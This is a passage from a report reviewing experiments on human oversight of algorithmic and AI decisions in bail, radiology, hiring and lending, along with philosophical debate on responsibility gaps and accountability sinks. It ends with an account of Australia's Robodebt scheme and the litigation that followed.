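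A reviewer needs some sense of when an algorithm is wrong to know when to override it, but these participants' ratings of its accuracy bore no relation to how accurate it had been on their cases. The more confident they were in their own predictions, the worse they did. When the algorithm gave a higher risk than people had estimated without it, it also influenced participants about 26% more strongly if the defendant was black. This was partly because they reacted to prior convictions, which the algorithm had already counted, as in the double counting that Amin and colleagues describe in their model.

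In a follow-up, *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, Green and Chen tried different ways of presenting the algorithm's advice. They had 1,156 people judge defendants and 732 judge loan applicants, 40 cases each. In both settings, participants did best when they had to write down their own estimate before seeing the algorithm's and could then revise it. Telling participants the real outcome after every case was the only form of advice that did not reliably improve on no advice. One outcome reveals little about a probability, which may help explain this result. A defendant with a 30% risk usually comes back to court, and so does one with a 10% risk. No arrangement led people to rely on the algorithm more when it was more accurate.

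Participants in both experiments had almost no information that the algorithm lacked, whereas a real reviewer might have spoken to the applicant. The defendants' profiles contained the five facts the algorithm used, plus race and gender. A participant could beat the algorithm only by making better use of the same facts, and formulas have outperformed people at that task since the 1920s.

### Radiologists with more information than the AI

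Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, gave reviewers information that the AI lacked. They recruited 227 professional radiologists to read chest X-rays from past patients. Each radiologist worked under four conditions: with the X-ray alone, with the AI's estimated probability of each disease, with the patient's clinical history, and with both the estimates and the history. The history, which the AI did not have, included the referring doctor's notes and laboratory results. Most of these diseases have no definitive test, so the researchers measured accuracy by agreement with a panel of five experienced chest specialists.

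The AI alone was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, but showing them its predictions did not improve their readings on average. Showing them the clinical history reduced their average error by 4%. The radiologists did move their estimates towards the AI's. Their readings improved when the AI gave a disease a very low probability and got worse when it gave an intermediate one, and the two effects cancelled out.

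Agarwal and colleagues trace this to two mistakes. The radiologists gave the AI's evidence too little weight compared with their own, which the researchers call automation neglect, the opposite of automation bias. They also counted evidence twice, by treating the AI's reading of the same X-ray as independent of their own. In the model that best fits the data, a radiologist combines the two sources like this:

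log(final odds) = 0.26 × log(AI's evidence) + 0.88 × log(her own odds)

Someone who gave each source its full weight would have a weight of 1 for both. Suppose a radiologist puts the chance of disease at 20%, or odds of one to four, and the AI's reading taken by itself would multiply the odds by four. She should move to 50% if the AI has detected something she missed, but stay at 20% if it has only detected a shadow she already took into account. With the weights above, she ends up at about 30% either way, which is too low in the first case and too high in the second. This also explains how people can give an algorithm too little weight on average and still be misled by it.

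The researchers then worked out who should read each X-ray, given the AI's prediction and a cost of about $10 for a radiologist's time. For one common finding, the AI should decide almost every case alone if missing a diagnosis costs less than $100. As that cost rises, more cases should go to a radiologist, but the share sent to one levels off at 51% even at very high costs. Most of those cases should go to a radiologist who does not see the AI's prediction, and few to one who does, although most hospitals would think of the second arrangement as safest. If radiologists combined the evidence correctly, many more cases should go to a radiologist who sees the prediction.

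The recommendation to divide the cases depends on what the AI can read. This system dates from 2019 and used only images. A newer one that also read the clinical notes would reduce the radiologists' advantage, and the share of cases worth sending to them might fall.

### Human-AI pairs against the better of the two

Experiments outside radiology have found similar results. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They measured differences in Hedges' *g*, roughly the gap between two averages divided by the typical spread of scores. On average, people with AI scored 0.64 higher than people alone, but 0.23 lower than whichever of the two was better alone.

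An organisation deciding whether to remove its human reviewer needs to know whether the reviewer improves on the algorithm alone. That depends heavily on whether people or the AI are better at the task on their own. Where people outperformed the AI, the two together did better than either, beating people alone by an average of 0.46. Where the AI outperformed people, adding a person lowered its performance by 0.54. In one set of experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues discuss, the AI was 73% accurate at two different tasks. People spotting fake hotel reviews were 55% accurate alone and 69% with the AI, which was still worse than the AI alone. People identifying birds were 81% accurate alone and 90% with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust the AI's advice.

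The overall average is less settled. *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that the loss disappears when the analysis covers only studies from 2022 and 2023. The benchmark is also demanding, because researchers learn which of the two was better only after running the experiment, while an organisation has to choose beforehand.

A newer analysis by the same team nevertheless found a larger loss. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find and code experiments from 420 papers on generative AI, which produces text or images. People with AI beat people alone by 0.53. In the 171 comparisons that also tested the AI by itself, the pair did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.35. Pairs did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of the task. This is a correlation across very different experiments, so it suggests a design worth testing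 but doesn't prove that it works. In the 2024 analysis, only three experiments had fixed such a division in advance, and in over 95% of the systems a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input.

### When checking isn't worth the effort

A reviewer may also accept advice she could have improved on because improving it is too much trouble, like the worker in Huang and colleagues' model. Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2026), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, express this in one line. Let *A* be the chance that the AI is right and *H* the chance that she would be right if she worked the case out herself. A right answer earns her *r*, a wrong one costs her *f*, and working it out costs her *c* in effort. She does better by accepting the AI's answer whenever

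*A* ≥ *H* − *c*/(*r* + *f*).

Suppose a person checking an AI's answers would be right 85% of the time if she did the work herself, and the AI is right 80% of the time. She gains $1 for a right answer and loses $1 for a wrong one, and the effort of working it out costs her 12 cents. Accepting the AI's answer earns her 60 cents on average and doing the work earns her 58, so she accepts. Her choice isn't automation bias, but a manager couldn't tell the difference from her record. Training wouldn't change her choice, but a bonus of about 14 cents for each correct answer she worked out herself would, because on average it would cover the effort.

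Holstein and colleagues tested three pay schemes on 180 online participants, 60 under each. Participants had five minutes to classify up to 30 distorted photographs. For each one, they saw the AI's answer and its confidence, and could accept that answer or solve the image themselves. The standard scheme paid 6p for any correct answer. The other two paid 3p for any correct answer, plus a bonus for each image that participants solved correctly themselves. One offered a 3p bonus on every image, and the other offered 6p only on images where the AI's confidence was low.

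| | No bonus | Bonus on every image | Bonus where the AI was unsure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted the AI's answer outright | 51% | 13% | 20% |
| Correct, all images | 64.3% | 63.2% | 65.3% |
| Correct, images where people usually beat the AI | 50% | 48% | 57% |
| Images finished | 25.4 | 26.9 | 23.6 |

The bonuses clearly changed what people did, but it is much less clear whether they improved the results. Although the paper reports the differences in overall accuracy as statistically significant, they amount to about a tenth of a standard deviation, and a gap that small between two groups of 60 people could easily be due to chance. Participants with the targeted bonus also worked more slowly. Multiplying accuracy by images finished gives roughly 15 correct answers for each of them, compared with 16 for those with no bonus, so an office with a backlog might not want the scheme.

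When every image carried a bonus, participants often chose to solve an image themselves but then entered the AI's answer. Sometimes they honestly agreed with it, but several wrote that they had done it for the money. An agency that rewarded staff for "independent review" could expect them to game the reward in the same way.

Other experiments also suggest that effort matters. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes one in which 2,784 people labelled data with an AI's help and corrected its mistakes less often when a correction took extra work. According to *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, recruiters in a 2022 experiment who had a high-quality AI read résumés less carefully, and performed worse, than those who had a deliberately imperfect one. Athey and colleagues had predicted that an organisation might want a less reliable AI for this reason. But effort doesn't explain everything.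 Agarwal and colleagues offered some of their radiologists a chance at a $120 bonus for accuracy, and it made no significant difference.

### AI interviewers and human recruiters

The largest recent experiment used AI at an earlier stage, the interview. In *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel (2025) worked with a recruitment company to randomly assign about 70,000 applicants for real jobs to an interview with a human recruiter, one with an AI voice agent, or a choice between the two. The jobs were entry-level customer service posts in the Philippines, according to ERE's *AI outperformed human interviewers in a new field study* (2025). In all three groups, human recruiters decided whom to hire after evaluating the interview and a standardised test.

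Applicants whom the AI interviewed were 12% more likely to get an offer, contrary to what professional recruiters had forecast. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of the field, reports that job starts and retention for at least a month rose by 18%. The higher retention suggests that the AI's interviews gave recruiters better material to judge, and that they didn't make more offers just by becoming less choosy. However, recruiters took about twice as long to review the AI interviews, according to eWeek's *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer*, and technical faults disrupted about 7% of those interviews.

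In Jabarian and Henkel's experiment, the AI gathered the information and a person decided whom to hire, so headlines about AI beating recruiters can mislead. This is the kind of divided work that did well in the 2026 meta-analysis. The experiment did not include a group in which software also chose whom to hire, so it can't show what the recruiters' judgement added.

In an interview with ASU News, *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026), a researcher describes a field experiment with evaluators making real loan decisions. The experiment varied whether they could see the main signals behind an algorithm's recommendation. The evaluators and the algorithm together outperformed either alone when the evaluators overrode it mainly in cases where its output seemed to contradict itself. Evaluators who disagreed with it too often made worse decisions.

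### When review helps

Reviewers' access to information separate from the algorithm's is the best-supported condition for useful review. The clinical history improved the radiologists' readings, while the AI's predictions didn't, and the child-welfare screeners in Allegheny County could catch faulty scores because they had the caller's account and the family's records. *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, a study of small business lending, finds that loan officers add value through "soft" information, which is hard to quantify, but that their own interests, aversion to algorithms and mental fatigue can destroy that value. An agency that gives reviewers only the score and the data behind it removes their main advantage.

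A reviewer also needs time to use what she knows, and the order in which she works matters as much as how much time she has. Green and Chen's participants did best when they committed to an estimate before seeing the algorithm's. This takes longer than glancing at a recommendation, and the software is usually bought to save time.

Caseload affects the quality of the time a reviewer spends on each case. The small business lending study found that judging loan officers on both the number and the quality of the loans they approved made their soft information more valuable and reduced the harm from their own interests, but worsened the effects of fatigue and algorithm aversion. Holstein and colleagues' targeted bonus also increased mental strain, which partly explains why participants who were offered it finished fewer images. Sending a reviewer fewer cases, chosen because she is likely to know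 more than the software, would avoid some of these problems. Agarwal and colleagues divide X-rays on that principle.

Nearly all of these experiments let participants make the final decision, so they can't show what happens when reviewers lack that authority. They do show that authority alone isn't enough, because Green and Chen's participants were free to reject every score and still did worse than the algorithm. But reviewers without authority can't correct a mistake when they spot one.

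There is only weak evidence that feedback helps. Seeing outcomes immediately didn't reliably help Green and Chen's participants, and a loan officer waits months or years to see how a loan turns out. A reviewer might learn more from a summary of how often her last few hundred overrides were right, but an experiment would have to test whether it changed her behaviour.

### Online participants and officials at work

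Green and Chen warn that members of the public may not behave as judges or loan officers do. Officials have training and often know facts that aren't in a written profile, so these experiments may underestimate what they add. *AutoAnalysis* found that online workers gained less from AI than other participants did. But officials also have backlogs, supervisors and reputations to protect, which anonymous participants don't, so the experiments could instead overestimate what officials add.

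Experiments also define success narrowly. A judge deciding on bail has to weigh the risk of a missed court date against the defendant's liberty, but participants who only estimate the risk don't have to make that choice. In a later paper, *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts*, Green and Chen (2020) warn that a score can make people more concerned with reducing risk at the expense of other values. A score could therefore improve a reviewer's predictions and still lead her to make worse decisions.

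Of the people tested, the radiologists worked in conditions closest to those of their normal jobs. They used an interface like their usual one, and their readings were about as good as the original readings by the hospital's own doctors for the same patients. But they knew that the cases were old and that their answers would not affect any patient's care.

Almost all participants were also new to the tool they used. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) recommends that trials measure how a tool's effect changes as people keep using it, since a reviewer may learn its weaknesses or stop looking for them. In Agarwal and colleagues' longest design, each radiologist made 240 readings, half of them with the AI's help. An official who handles 40 claims a day handles 240 in six days.

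## Who is to blame when no person decided: arguments and experiments

Suppose a benefits agency's software refuses a man help with his rent because it wrongly counts a loan from his sister as wages. No official looks at the claim, and he loses his flat. Philosophers disagree about whom he should blame, and their answers range from nobody to almost everyone who worked on the system. Psychologists have studied whom people actually blame in such cases.

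### Nissenbaum's four barriers

In 1996 Helen Nissenbaum, a philosopher of technology, argued that computers were making it harder to hold anyone to account. Following the philosopher Joel Feinberg, she held that people are to blame for a harm when they cause it through a faulty action. She described four barriers to establishing what caused a harm, whether anyone was at fault or who should answer for it. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022), which Nissenbaum co-wrote, restates her argument and applies it to machine learning.

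She called one of these barriers "many hands". The decision to refuse the man might depend on the agency's managers, a vendor's engineers, another department's wage records and a model that a third company trained. None of them made the whole decision. Reused models make this harder, because a model that many people built becomes one part of a system that many others build. Cooper and colleagues still regard tracing a harm through these layers as a solvable technical problem.

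Another barrier is the belief that bugs are inevitable. If everybody expects software to contain errors, no particular error seems to be anyone's fault. Machine learning makes this excuse more plausible, because a model that works as promised will still get some cases wrong. Cooper and colleagues imagine a skin cancer detector with a promised accuracy of 94%. As long as it meets that figure, its developers can describe every wrong diagnosis as expected. If its accuracy later drops, they can call the problem a bug, even if the cause was their negligence.

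Staff can also use the computer as a scapegoat. An official who tells the man that "the system" refused him has named a cause, but Nissenbaum compares this to blaming the bullet for a shooting. The remaining barrier, which she calls ownership without liability, is that software companies own their products but use licence terms to disclaim responsibility for the harm those products cause.

All four barriers hide or protect people who may well be at fault, which is different from nobody being at fault. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025), a handbook chapter, illustrates the difference with the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a ferry that capsized off Belgium in 1987, killing nearly 200 people. One crew member had gone to sleep and left the doors open, another person had failed to check them, and the designers had not put a warning light in the captain's cabin. Several people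 deserved some blame, though it was hard to say how much each deserved.

### Matthias's responsibility gap

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argued that nobody can be held responsible for what some machines do. He started with ordinary products. If a candle burns down a house in normal use, we hold the person who lit it responsible, but if it explodes, we hold the manufacturer responsible. This works because the manufacturer decides what the product will do, and the user can then control it.

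A machine that keeps learning after its sale doesn't fit this division. Matthias imagines a lift that learns the traffic patterns of an office tower and one day strands an executive on the 34th floor for half an hour, which costs his company a lot of money. The manufacturer didn't write the rule that caused the delay and couldn't have predicted it. It also couldn't have removed all such errors in advance, because the lift learns by trial and error.

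The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. People are to blame for what a machine does only if they had enough control over it, which requires being able to foresee what it would do.
2. The makers and users of learning machines lack that control and foresight over some of what the machines do.
3. The machines themselves can't be to blame.
4. Therefore, nobody is to blame for some of the harm that learning machines cause.

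Most philosophers in this debate accept that today's machines can't be to blame, although *How AI Systems Can Be Blameworthy* defends the opposite view. According to *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies*, blaming someone makes sense only if other people's reactions can affect them, and software feels neither shame nor punishment.

The premise about control applies to fewer systems than it may seem. Matthias writes that errors in conventional software are always the programmer's, because a programmer can inspect and correct every line. On his view, the Dutch student grants system therefore left no responsibility gap. If the rent software applied a written rule that counted all bank deposits as wages, he would hold whoever wrote the rule responsible. A model that learned from past claims and then stopped changing falls in between, because its makers can test it but can't read its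 rules.

### Testing the argument on the refused claim

If the rent software learned from past claims, nobody controlled the decision about this man. But the agency's managers chose to use the software, set the threshold, and let refusals take effect before anyone had looked at them. They could have changed any of these choices.

*Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* argues that such earlier choices are enough for responsibility, using the example of a driver with epilepsy who has a seizure at the wheel and injures a cyclist. He could not control the car at that moment, but he knew that a seizure was possible and chose to drive anyway, so he is responsible for the risk he took. Porter reaches a similar conclusion in a thesis on autonomous systems, tracing responsibility for unforeseen harms to the people who delegated the task. By this reasoning, someone can be responsible for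 an individual refusal without having controlled it.

Foresight is a matter of degree too. Suppose the agency's tests showed that the software wrongly refuses 2% of valid claims, and the agency receives 50,000 valid claims a year. Nobody could have predicted that this man would lose his flat, but the managers could expect about 1,000 people a year to be wrongly refused, as he was. Matthias anticipates this reply and says that a statistic, such as the share of lifts that run close to their best performance, is no guarantee against errors and so doesn't help to assign responsibility. That is a fair answer to the complaint that somebody should have prevented this particular error, but a poor one to the complaint that managers who expected 1,000 wrongful refusals arranged no check on any of them.

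An agency that never tested its software couldn't plead ignorance either. A driver who causes an accident by running a red light is responsible even if she didn't know the rule, because drivers have a duty to know it. Managers who hand decisions to software have a similar duty to find out how it fails. The less predictable the software is, the more care they must take, so unpredictability can be a reason to blame them more.

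*Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* concedes that there may be a responsibility gap when nobody could have foreseen even the kind of error that occurred. For example, an agency might test its software carefully and have staff check refusals, and the software might still fail in a way that no reasonable test would have revealed. But careful officials make honest mistakes too, and often nobody is to blame for those. Matthias himself describes a technician who loses a remotely controlled Mars vehicle in a sandstorm through no fault of his own, and says that society bears the cost. His argument is therefore worrying only if learning machines make blameless harm much more common. He doesn't measure whether they do, and it seems unlikely for agencies that process thousands of similar claims and can count their errors.

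### Critics who deny the gap

Tigard rejects the idea of a responsibility gap in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*. *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* summarises his argument as a dilemma. If we can trace the harm to a person, we can hold that person responsible. If we can't, and the machine isn't an appropriate target of blame either, then it is a mistake to demand somebody to blame, and there is no gap.

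The second half of the dilemma is less convincing than the first. Matthias already agreed that blaming anybody in such cases would be unjust. He worried about what happens to morality and law when such cases become frequent, and that worry remains whether or not we use the word "gap". Tigard has a better reply in another passage, which *Find the Gap* quotes. He says we often hold others to account because "we want to see that the future is better than the past", not because they deserve to suffer. On this view, it makes sense to confront the software's designers even if they did nothing wrong, since they are the people who can change it.

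Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility*, thinks there are too many responsible people rather than too few. By responsibility he means a duty to answer for a harm, which falls on anyone who caused it and was obliged to guard against harm of that type. His example is a lorry driver who kills a child through bad luck. The driver isn't at fault, but it would be callous to tell the parents that the death had nothing to do with him. He owes them an account of what happened and an assurance that he took care. The agency's managers, the vendor's engineers and the people who tested the rent software might all owe the tenant something similar.

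If a dozen people owe the man an explanation, each can leave it to the others. In *Responsibility and Automated Decision-Making*, on the Blog of the APA, Trystan Goetze proposes that developers and deployers take responsibility without waiting for anyone to prove fault, as parents do when their child breaks something. Goetze says developers and deployers should explain the decision, apologise and repair the damage, and should replace the system if they can't explain how it decides. The proposal relies on professional conscience, which is weakest when taking responsibility would be expensive.

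*Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* argues that some responsibility gaps are welcome, because a machine can relieve people of the burden of making tragic choices, in which every option wrongs somebody. This might apply to deciding which of two patients gets the last intensive care bed. It doesn't apply to the rent claim, which had a right answer because the man was entitled to the money.

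### Compensation without blame

Matthias says he mostly treats moral and legal responsibility, including liability, together. This makes the gap look wider than it is, because someone can owe compensation without being to blame. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* notes that people often conflate moral and legal responsibility.

A person is negligent if they fail to take reasonable care against a foreseeable kind of harm, even if they didn't foresee the particular accident. If the agency knew that its software sometimes mistook loans for wages and did nothing, the man could argue that it was negligent without showing that anyone expected the mistake in his case. Strict liability makes a party pay even if it took every reasonable precaution. According to Goetze, Nissenbaum proposed in the 1990s that software developers should be strictly liable for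 their products, as manufacturers of hazardous materials can be. A government could also pay victims from a public fund, which would spread the cost among taxpayers.

The man might get his rent and still feel wronged, because nobody has acknowledged that the agency treated him unfairly. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* replies that people can acknowledge this without blaming anyone, just as mourners at a funeral affirm that the dead person mattered without accusing anyone. The chapter also argues that blame isn't always necessary to prevent a repetition, since a programmer may be able to correct the software. Both points are sound, but somebody at the agency still has to find the error, correct it and write the apology. Without blame or liability, they may have little reason to do so.

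### Blaming the nearest worker

In practice, blame can also fall on someone who deserves little of it. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) names such people after the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the driver. They are workers who have limited control over an automated system but take the blame when it fails, which protects the reputation of the technology and the people behind it.

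One of her main examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A valve jammed open and cooling water drained out. The operators thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps, which made the accident much worse. Two weeks later, the *Los Angeles Times* blamed the accident primarily on human error in a headline. But the control room had no direct indicator of the water level in the steam generator tank, and the gauge the operators used instead was misleading. Managers had also ignored recurring problems with the plant's filters and told staff to cut corners when testing valves.

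Elish accepts that the operators' actions contributed to the accident. She objects that less attention went to the people who designed the control room and ran the plant, although they had created the conditions for those mistakes. She chose well-known accidents, so her cases show how a crumple zone can form but not how often one does. Her cases were also sudden, public disasters, whereas a wrongful refusal of benefits usually harms one person out of public view. A benefits office may not need someone to blame until journalists find hundreds of such refusals.

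### When nobody can be reached

The writer Dan Davies describes nearly the opposite problem. In an interview for Salon's *Why the world stopped making sense* (2025), he defines an accountability sink as an arrangement that produces a decision with "no identifiable human being as its owner". His book *The Unaccountability Machine* gives the example of an airline gate attendant who tells a passenger she has lost her seat. The attendant didn't make the decision and can't change it, and company policy prevents the passenger from speaking to anyone who can.

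Working Library's *Accountability sinks* quotes what Davies calls the fundamental law of accountability, that people can be accountable for a decision exactly to the extent that they can change it. By this rule, it would be wrong to blame either the gate attendant or an official who must sign whatever the software produces.

Managers create some accountability sinks deliberately to protect themselves, but Davies argues in *the plurality of accountability (sinks)* that others are a by-product of making decisions on a large scale. He uses the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* to show how hard it can be to identify a culprit. One can blame engineers who ignored warnings about rubber seals, poor communication with NASA, a change in NASA's launch policy, or the competition for funds that made NASA keep to a busy schedule. All four explanations can be true. Davies concludes that the question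 of who is *really* to blame may have no answer, though this doesn't excuse an agency that gives claimants nobody to contact.

Crumple zones and accountability sinks are different failures, and they should appear in different places:

| | Moral crumple zone | Accountability sink |
|---|---|---|
| Most likely when | A worker signs or monitors the software's decisions | The software decides alone, or staff can't change its decisions |
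| What happens after an error | The worker takes the blame | Complaints reach nobody with the power to act |
| What the organisation misses | The faults in its system | The error itself |
| How an investigator could detect it | Compare the worker's punishment with her control | Follow a complaint and see who can reverse the decision |

An agency could therefore replace one failure with the other by adding nominal review. The man's refusal letter would then have an official's name on it, but if she has two minutes per file and no power to change the outcome, he is no better off and she may lose her job. One failure can also follow the other, when complaints go nowhere for years and then a scandal breaks and the agency disciplines a junior official. Both theories would be wrong about an agency where claimants quickly reach a manager who can reverse decisions and who answers for them.

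Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) distinguish four responsibility gaps: in culpability, moral accountability, public accountability and active responsibility. Matthias's gap is in culpability. An accountability sink fits better under public accountability, because a manager may clearly be culpable even though the claimant can't get an explanation from anyone.

### Responsibility in Luhmann's sense

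Besio, Fedtke and colleagues, in *Algorithmic responsibility without accountability*, explain why organisations might find algorithms useful even though nobody can hold an algorithm to account. They take their terms from the German sociologist Niklas Luhmann, for whom taking responsibility means absorbing uncertainty. For example, an official reads a confusing file of payslips and bank statements and writes "not eligible". Her colleagues in the payments office treat this as settled and don't read the file again, so she has absorbed the uncertainty for them. She is also accountable, because her superiors can blame her if she is wrong.

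Besio and colleagues argue that an algorithm can take over the first of these roles but not the second. It turns the same file into a definite answer that other staff can act on, but blaming it for an error achieves nothing. Responsibility is then divided between people and technology, and accountability becomes disputed. They expect this mismatch to affect organisations' internal trust and capacity to innovate.

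This unusual meaning of "responsibility" doesn't imply that algorithms deserve praise or blame, so it is compatible with Busuioc's view that people remain responsible for these systems. It also gives a reason why an organisation may not notice at first that nobody is accountable. Work continues as smoothly as before, and staff only find out when a decision turns out to be wrong.

### Whom people blame

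Experiments suggest that organisations can escape some blame by using an algorithm. *Algorithmic discrimination causes less moral outrage than human discrimination* (Bigman, Wilson and colleagues, 2023) reports eight studies in which participants judged sex discrimination in hiring by either an algorithm or a person. The samples included online participants, a group chosen to resemble the general population, and technology workers. People felt less outrage when an algorithm had discriminated, and they were less likely to hold the company responsible or find it legally liable, mainly because they didn't think the algorithm had a prejudiced motive.

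If real juries and customers react in the same way, a company could avoid some of the blame for a biased process by automating it, without making it any fairer. Automation may remove less of the blame for the refused rent claim, because an official who mistook the loan for wages would not have acted from prejudice either.

When a person and a machine share a task, people may blame the person more. In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (2020), Awad, Levine and colleagues asked participants about imaginary accidents in which a car controlled jointly by a human and a machine killed a pedestrian. If only one of the two drivers had made an error, participants blamed that driver more, whether human or machine. If both had, participants blamed the machine less. Elish's theory would predict this, although people might judge a clerk who signs a faulty refusal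 less harshly than a driver.

Delegation also changes how people behave before anything goes wrong. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (2025), Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues paid participants according to the die rolls they reported, so they could earn more by lying. About 95% were honest when they reported the rolls themselves. When they could have a machine report the rolls and only had to set it a general goal, somewhere between accuracy and profit, fewer than one in five were honest. This let them cheat without telling the machine to lie. Similarly, a manager who tells a vendor to cut overpayments might cause wrongful refusals she would never have ordered directly.

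### When people accept a machine's decision

Acceptance depends on the kind of decision. Lee (2018), in *Understanding perception of algorithmic decisions*, gave participants descriptions of decisions made by either a manager or an algorithm. Participants thought the two were about equally fair at mechanical tasks, such as scheduling shifts. They considered the algorithm less fair, and trusted it less, for hiring and evaluating staff, which they thought required human skills.

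People object more strongly to machines making decisions when the decision is a moral one. Bigman and Gray (2018), in *People are averse to machines making moral decisions*, found this in nine studies covering driving, law, medicine and the military. The objection persisted when the outcome was good, so better accuracy alone might not overcome it. Limiting the machine to an advisory role showed some promise. This finding could encourage agencies to add a human reviewer for appearances, whether or not the reviewer improves the decisions.

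People's reactions also depend on the outcome. *Thumbs Up or Down* (Yalcin, Lim and colleagues, 2022) reports ten studies comparing how customers reacted when an algorithm or a person accepted or rejected their applications. Successful applicants reacted less positively if an algorithm had accepted them, because they found it harder to take the decision as a sign of their own merit. Who decided made less difference to rejected applicants, because they found it easy to blame something other than themselves in either case. Managers had not predicted this pattern.

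## Public inquiries into automated government decisions

The experiments on blame mostly used imaginary cases, but after a real failure, a court or an inquiry can make officials hand over documents and answer questions. Two of the fullest records produced this way concern public benefits. Australia used its Robodebt scheme to demand repayments from people who had received welfare, and Michigan used its MiDAS system to accuse unemployed people of fraud. In both, software handled many cases from the first suspicion to the demand for money before any official had looked at them.

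### How Robodebt produced false debts

Australia's Department of Human Services, which paid welfare through Centrelink, had long compared the earnings people reported with tax records. This turned up about 300,000 discrepancies a year, of which staff could investigate only the riskiest 20,000, according to *Centrelink's automated debt raising and recovery system* (Glenn, 2017), a report by the acting Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government. An officer would ask the person for payslips and, if that failed, use legal powers to get payroll records from the employer. The department's guidelines allowed officers to estimate fortnightly earnings from an annual total only "if every possible means of obtaining the actual income information has been attempted".

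In early 2015 the department proposed to review every discrepancy since 2010–11. Software would send the letters and calculate the debts, people would enter their own evidence online, and the department would stop asking employers for records. It planned about 783,000 reviews for 2016–17, 39 times the previous number. The government expected the budget package containing the scheme to save 1.7 billion Australian dollars over five years.

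If someone didn't reply, or left gaps in their reply, the software took the income on their tax record and spread it evenly over the period the employer said they had worked. But the law based welfare payments on what a person earned in each fortnight.

An invented example with simplified rules shows the problem. A casual cook earns $2,000 a fortnight for the first half of the year and nothing in the second half, though her employer still lists her as an employee. In the second half she claims a benefit of $600 a fortnight and correctly reports no earnings. The benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar of income above $200. The software divides the $26,000 on her tax record for the year by 26 fortnights.

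| Second half of the year | What happened | What the software calculates |
|---|---|---|
| Income per fortnight | $0 | $1,000 |
| Benefit due per fortnight | $600 | $200 |
| Benefit paid per fortnight | $600 | $600 |
| Overpayment over 13 fortnights | $0 | $5,200 |

The department also added a 10% recovery fee if a person gave no excuse for misreporting, which would bring her bill to $5,720. The annual total and the arithmetic were both correct.

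Averaging can also err in a claimant's favour. Under the same invented rules, someone who earns $300 in one fortnight and nothing in the next should lose $50 of benefit, but the average is $150 a fortnight, so the software would deduct nothing. Other errors came from the records. Glenn describes a student who works two weeks in each holiday, but whose employer reports one continuous job from the first day to the last. Some people had told Centrelink that they worked for "Maccas", and the software didn't match this to the McDonald's on their tax record.

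An officer could have resolved the McDonald's problem with one phone call. But until January 2017 the first letter gave no telephone number and told people, many of whom had left welfare years earlier, to go online within 21 days. In the department's pilot, only 40% of people got in touch after the first letter, so the department had reason to expect that many would not respond. The Royal Commission that later investigated the scheme found "no meaningful human intervention in the calculation and notification of debts" at this stage, as quoted in AIhub's *The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt* (2023).

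### How many debts were wrong

The Australian government unlawfully claimed at least $1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about $751 million from 381,000 of them, according to the judgment that approved the first settlement of a class action, *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (Murphy, 2021). At the old rate of 20,000 investigations a year, staff would have needed more than 21 years to investigate 433,000 people.

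Robodebt has no single error rate, because a debt could be legally invalid even if the person had been overpaid. Murphy declared every debt that relied only on averaged tax data invalid. A later settlement has a separate category for people whose debts, when staff recalculated them without averaging, were at least as large as the amount the government had taken.

A figure of 20% also circulated in 2017 as an error rate. It was the share of cases in which the department raised no debt after contact with the person, and Glenn pointed out that manual investigations had produced similar figures, from 17% in 2007 to about 26% in 2010. This correction is fair, but the figure can't measure errors among people who never replied, whose debts depended most on averaging. Glenn asked whether the department had modelled how many debts would be too high, and it had not.

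Glenn nevertheless concluded that the debts were accurate, given the information the department had when it made each decision. But the department had just stopped collecting the information that would have shown otherwise. He recommended clearer letters and more help for claimants, but left averaging in place. In April 2019 his office reported "significant progress" on those recommendations (Commonwealth Ombudsman, 2019).

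The scheme ran for another seven months. People who appealed to a tribunal had often won, and the tribunal had repeatedly rejected averaging as proof of a debt, but the department kept using averaging for everyone else. In November 2019 lawyers filed the class action and the government announced that it would no longer raise debts on averages alone. It cancelled the existing debts based on averages alone in 2020.

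### Who answered for Robodebt

Lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy, had warned in late 2014 that averaging might not comply with the law. According to the Royal Commission, quoted in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (Beach, 2026), the minister, Scott Morrison, signed a document in February 2015 which noted that the plan would need new legislation. The Commission said that by March the proposal for cabinet left out averaging, said no legislation was necessary and falsely stated that the way officials assessed income would not change.

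Murphy had seen little of this in 2021. He thought ministers and senior officials should have known that averaging was unreliable, but he found little evidence that they knew it was unlawful. He remarked that one should usually choose a "stuff-up" over a conspiracy as the explanation. The government settled for about $112 million without admitting liability.

The Royal Commission, which began in August 2022, then published thousands of documents, many of which the claimants' lawyers had never seen. The documents supported a new claim of misfeasance in public office. To prove it, claimants must show that an official acted beyond their powers and knew, or didn't care, that they were doing so and that people would probably suffer. No court ruled on the claim. The government agreed in 2025 to pay up to $548.5 million more. Beach, who called the scheme "a fiasco in public administration", approved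 the settlement in June 2026.

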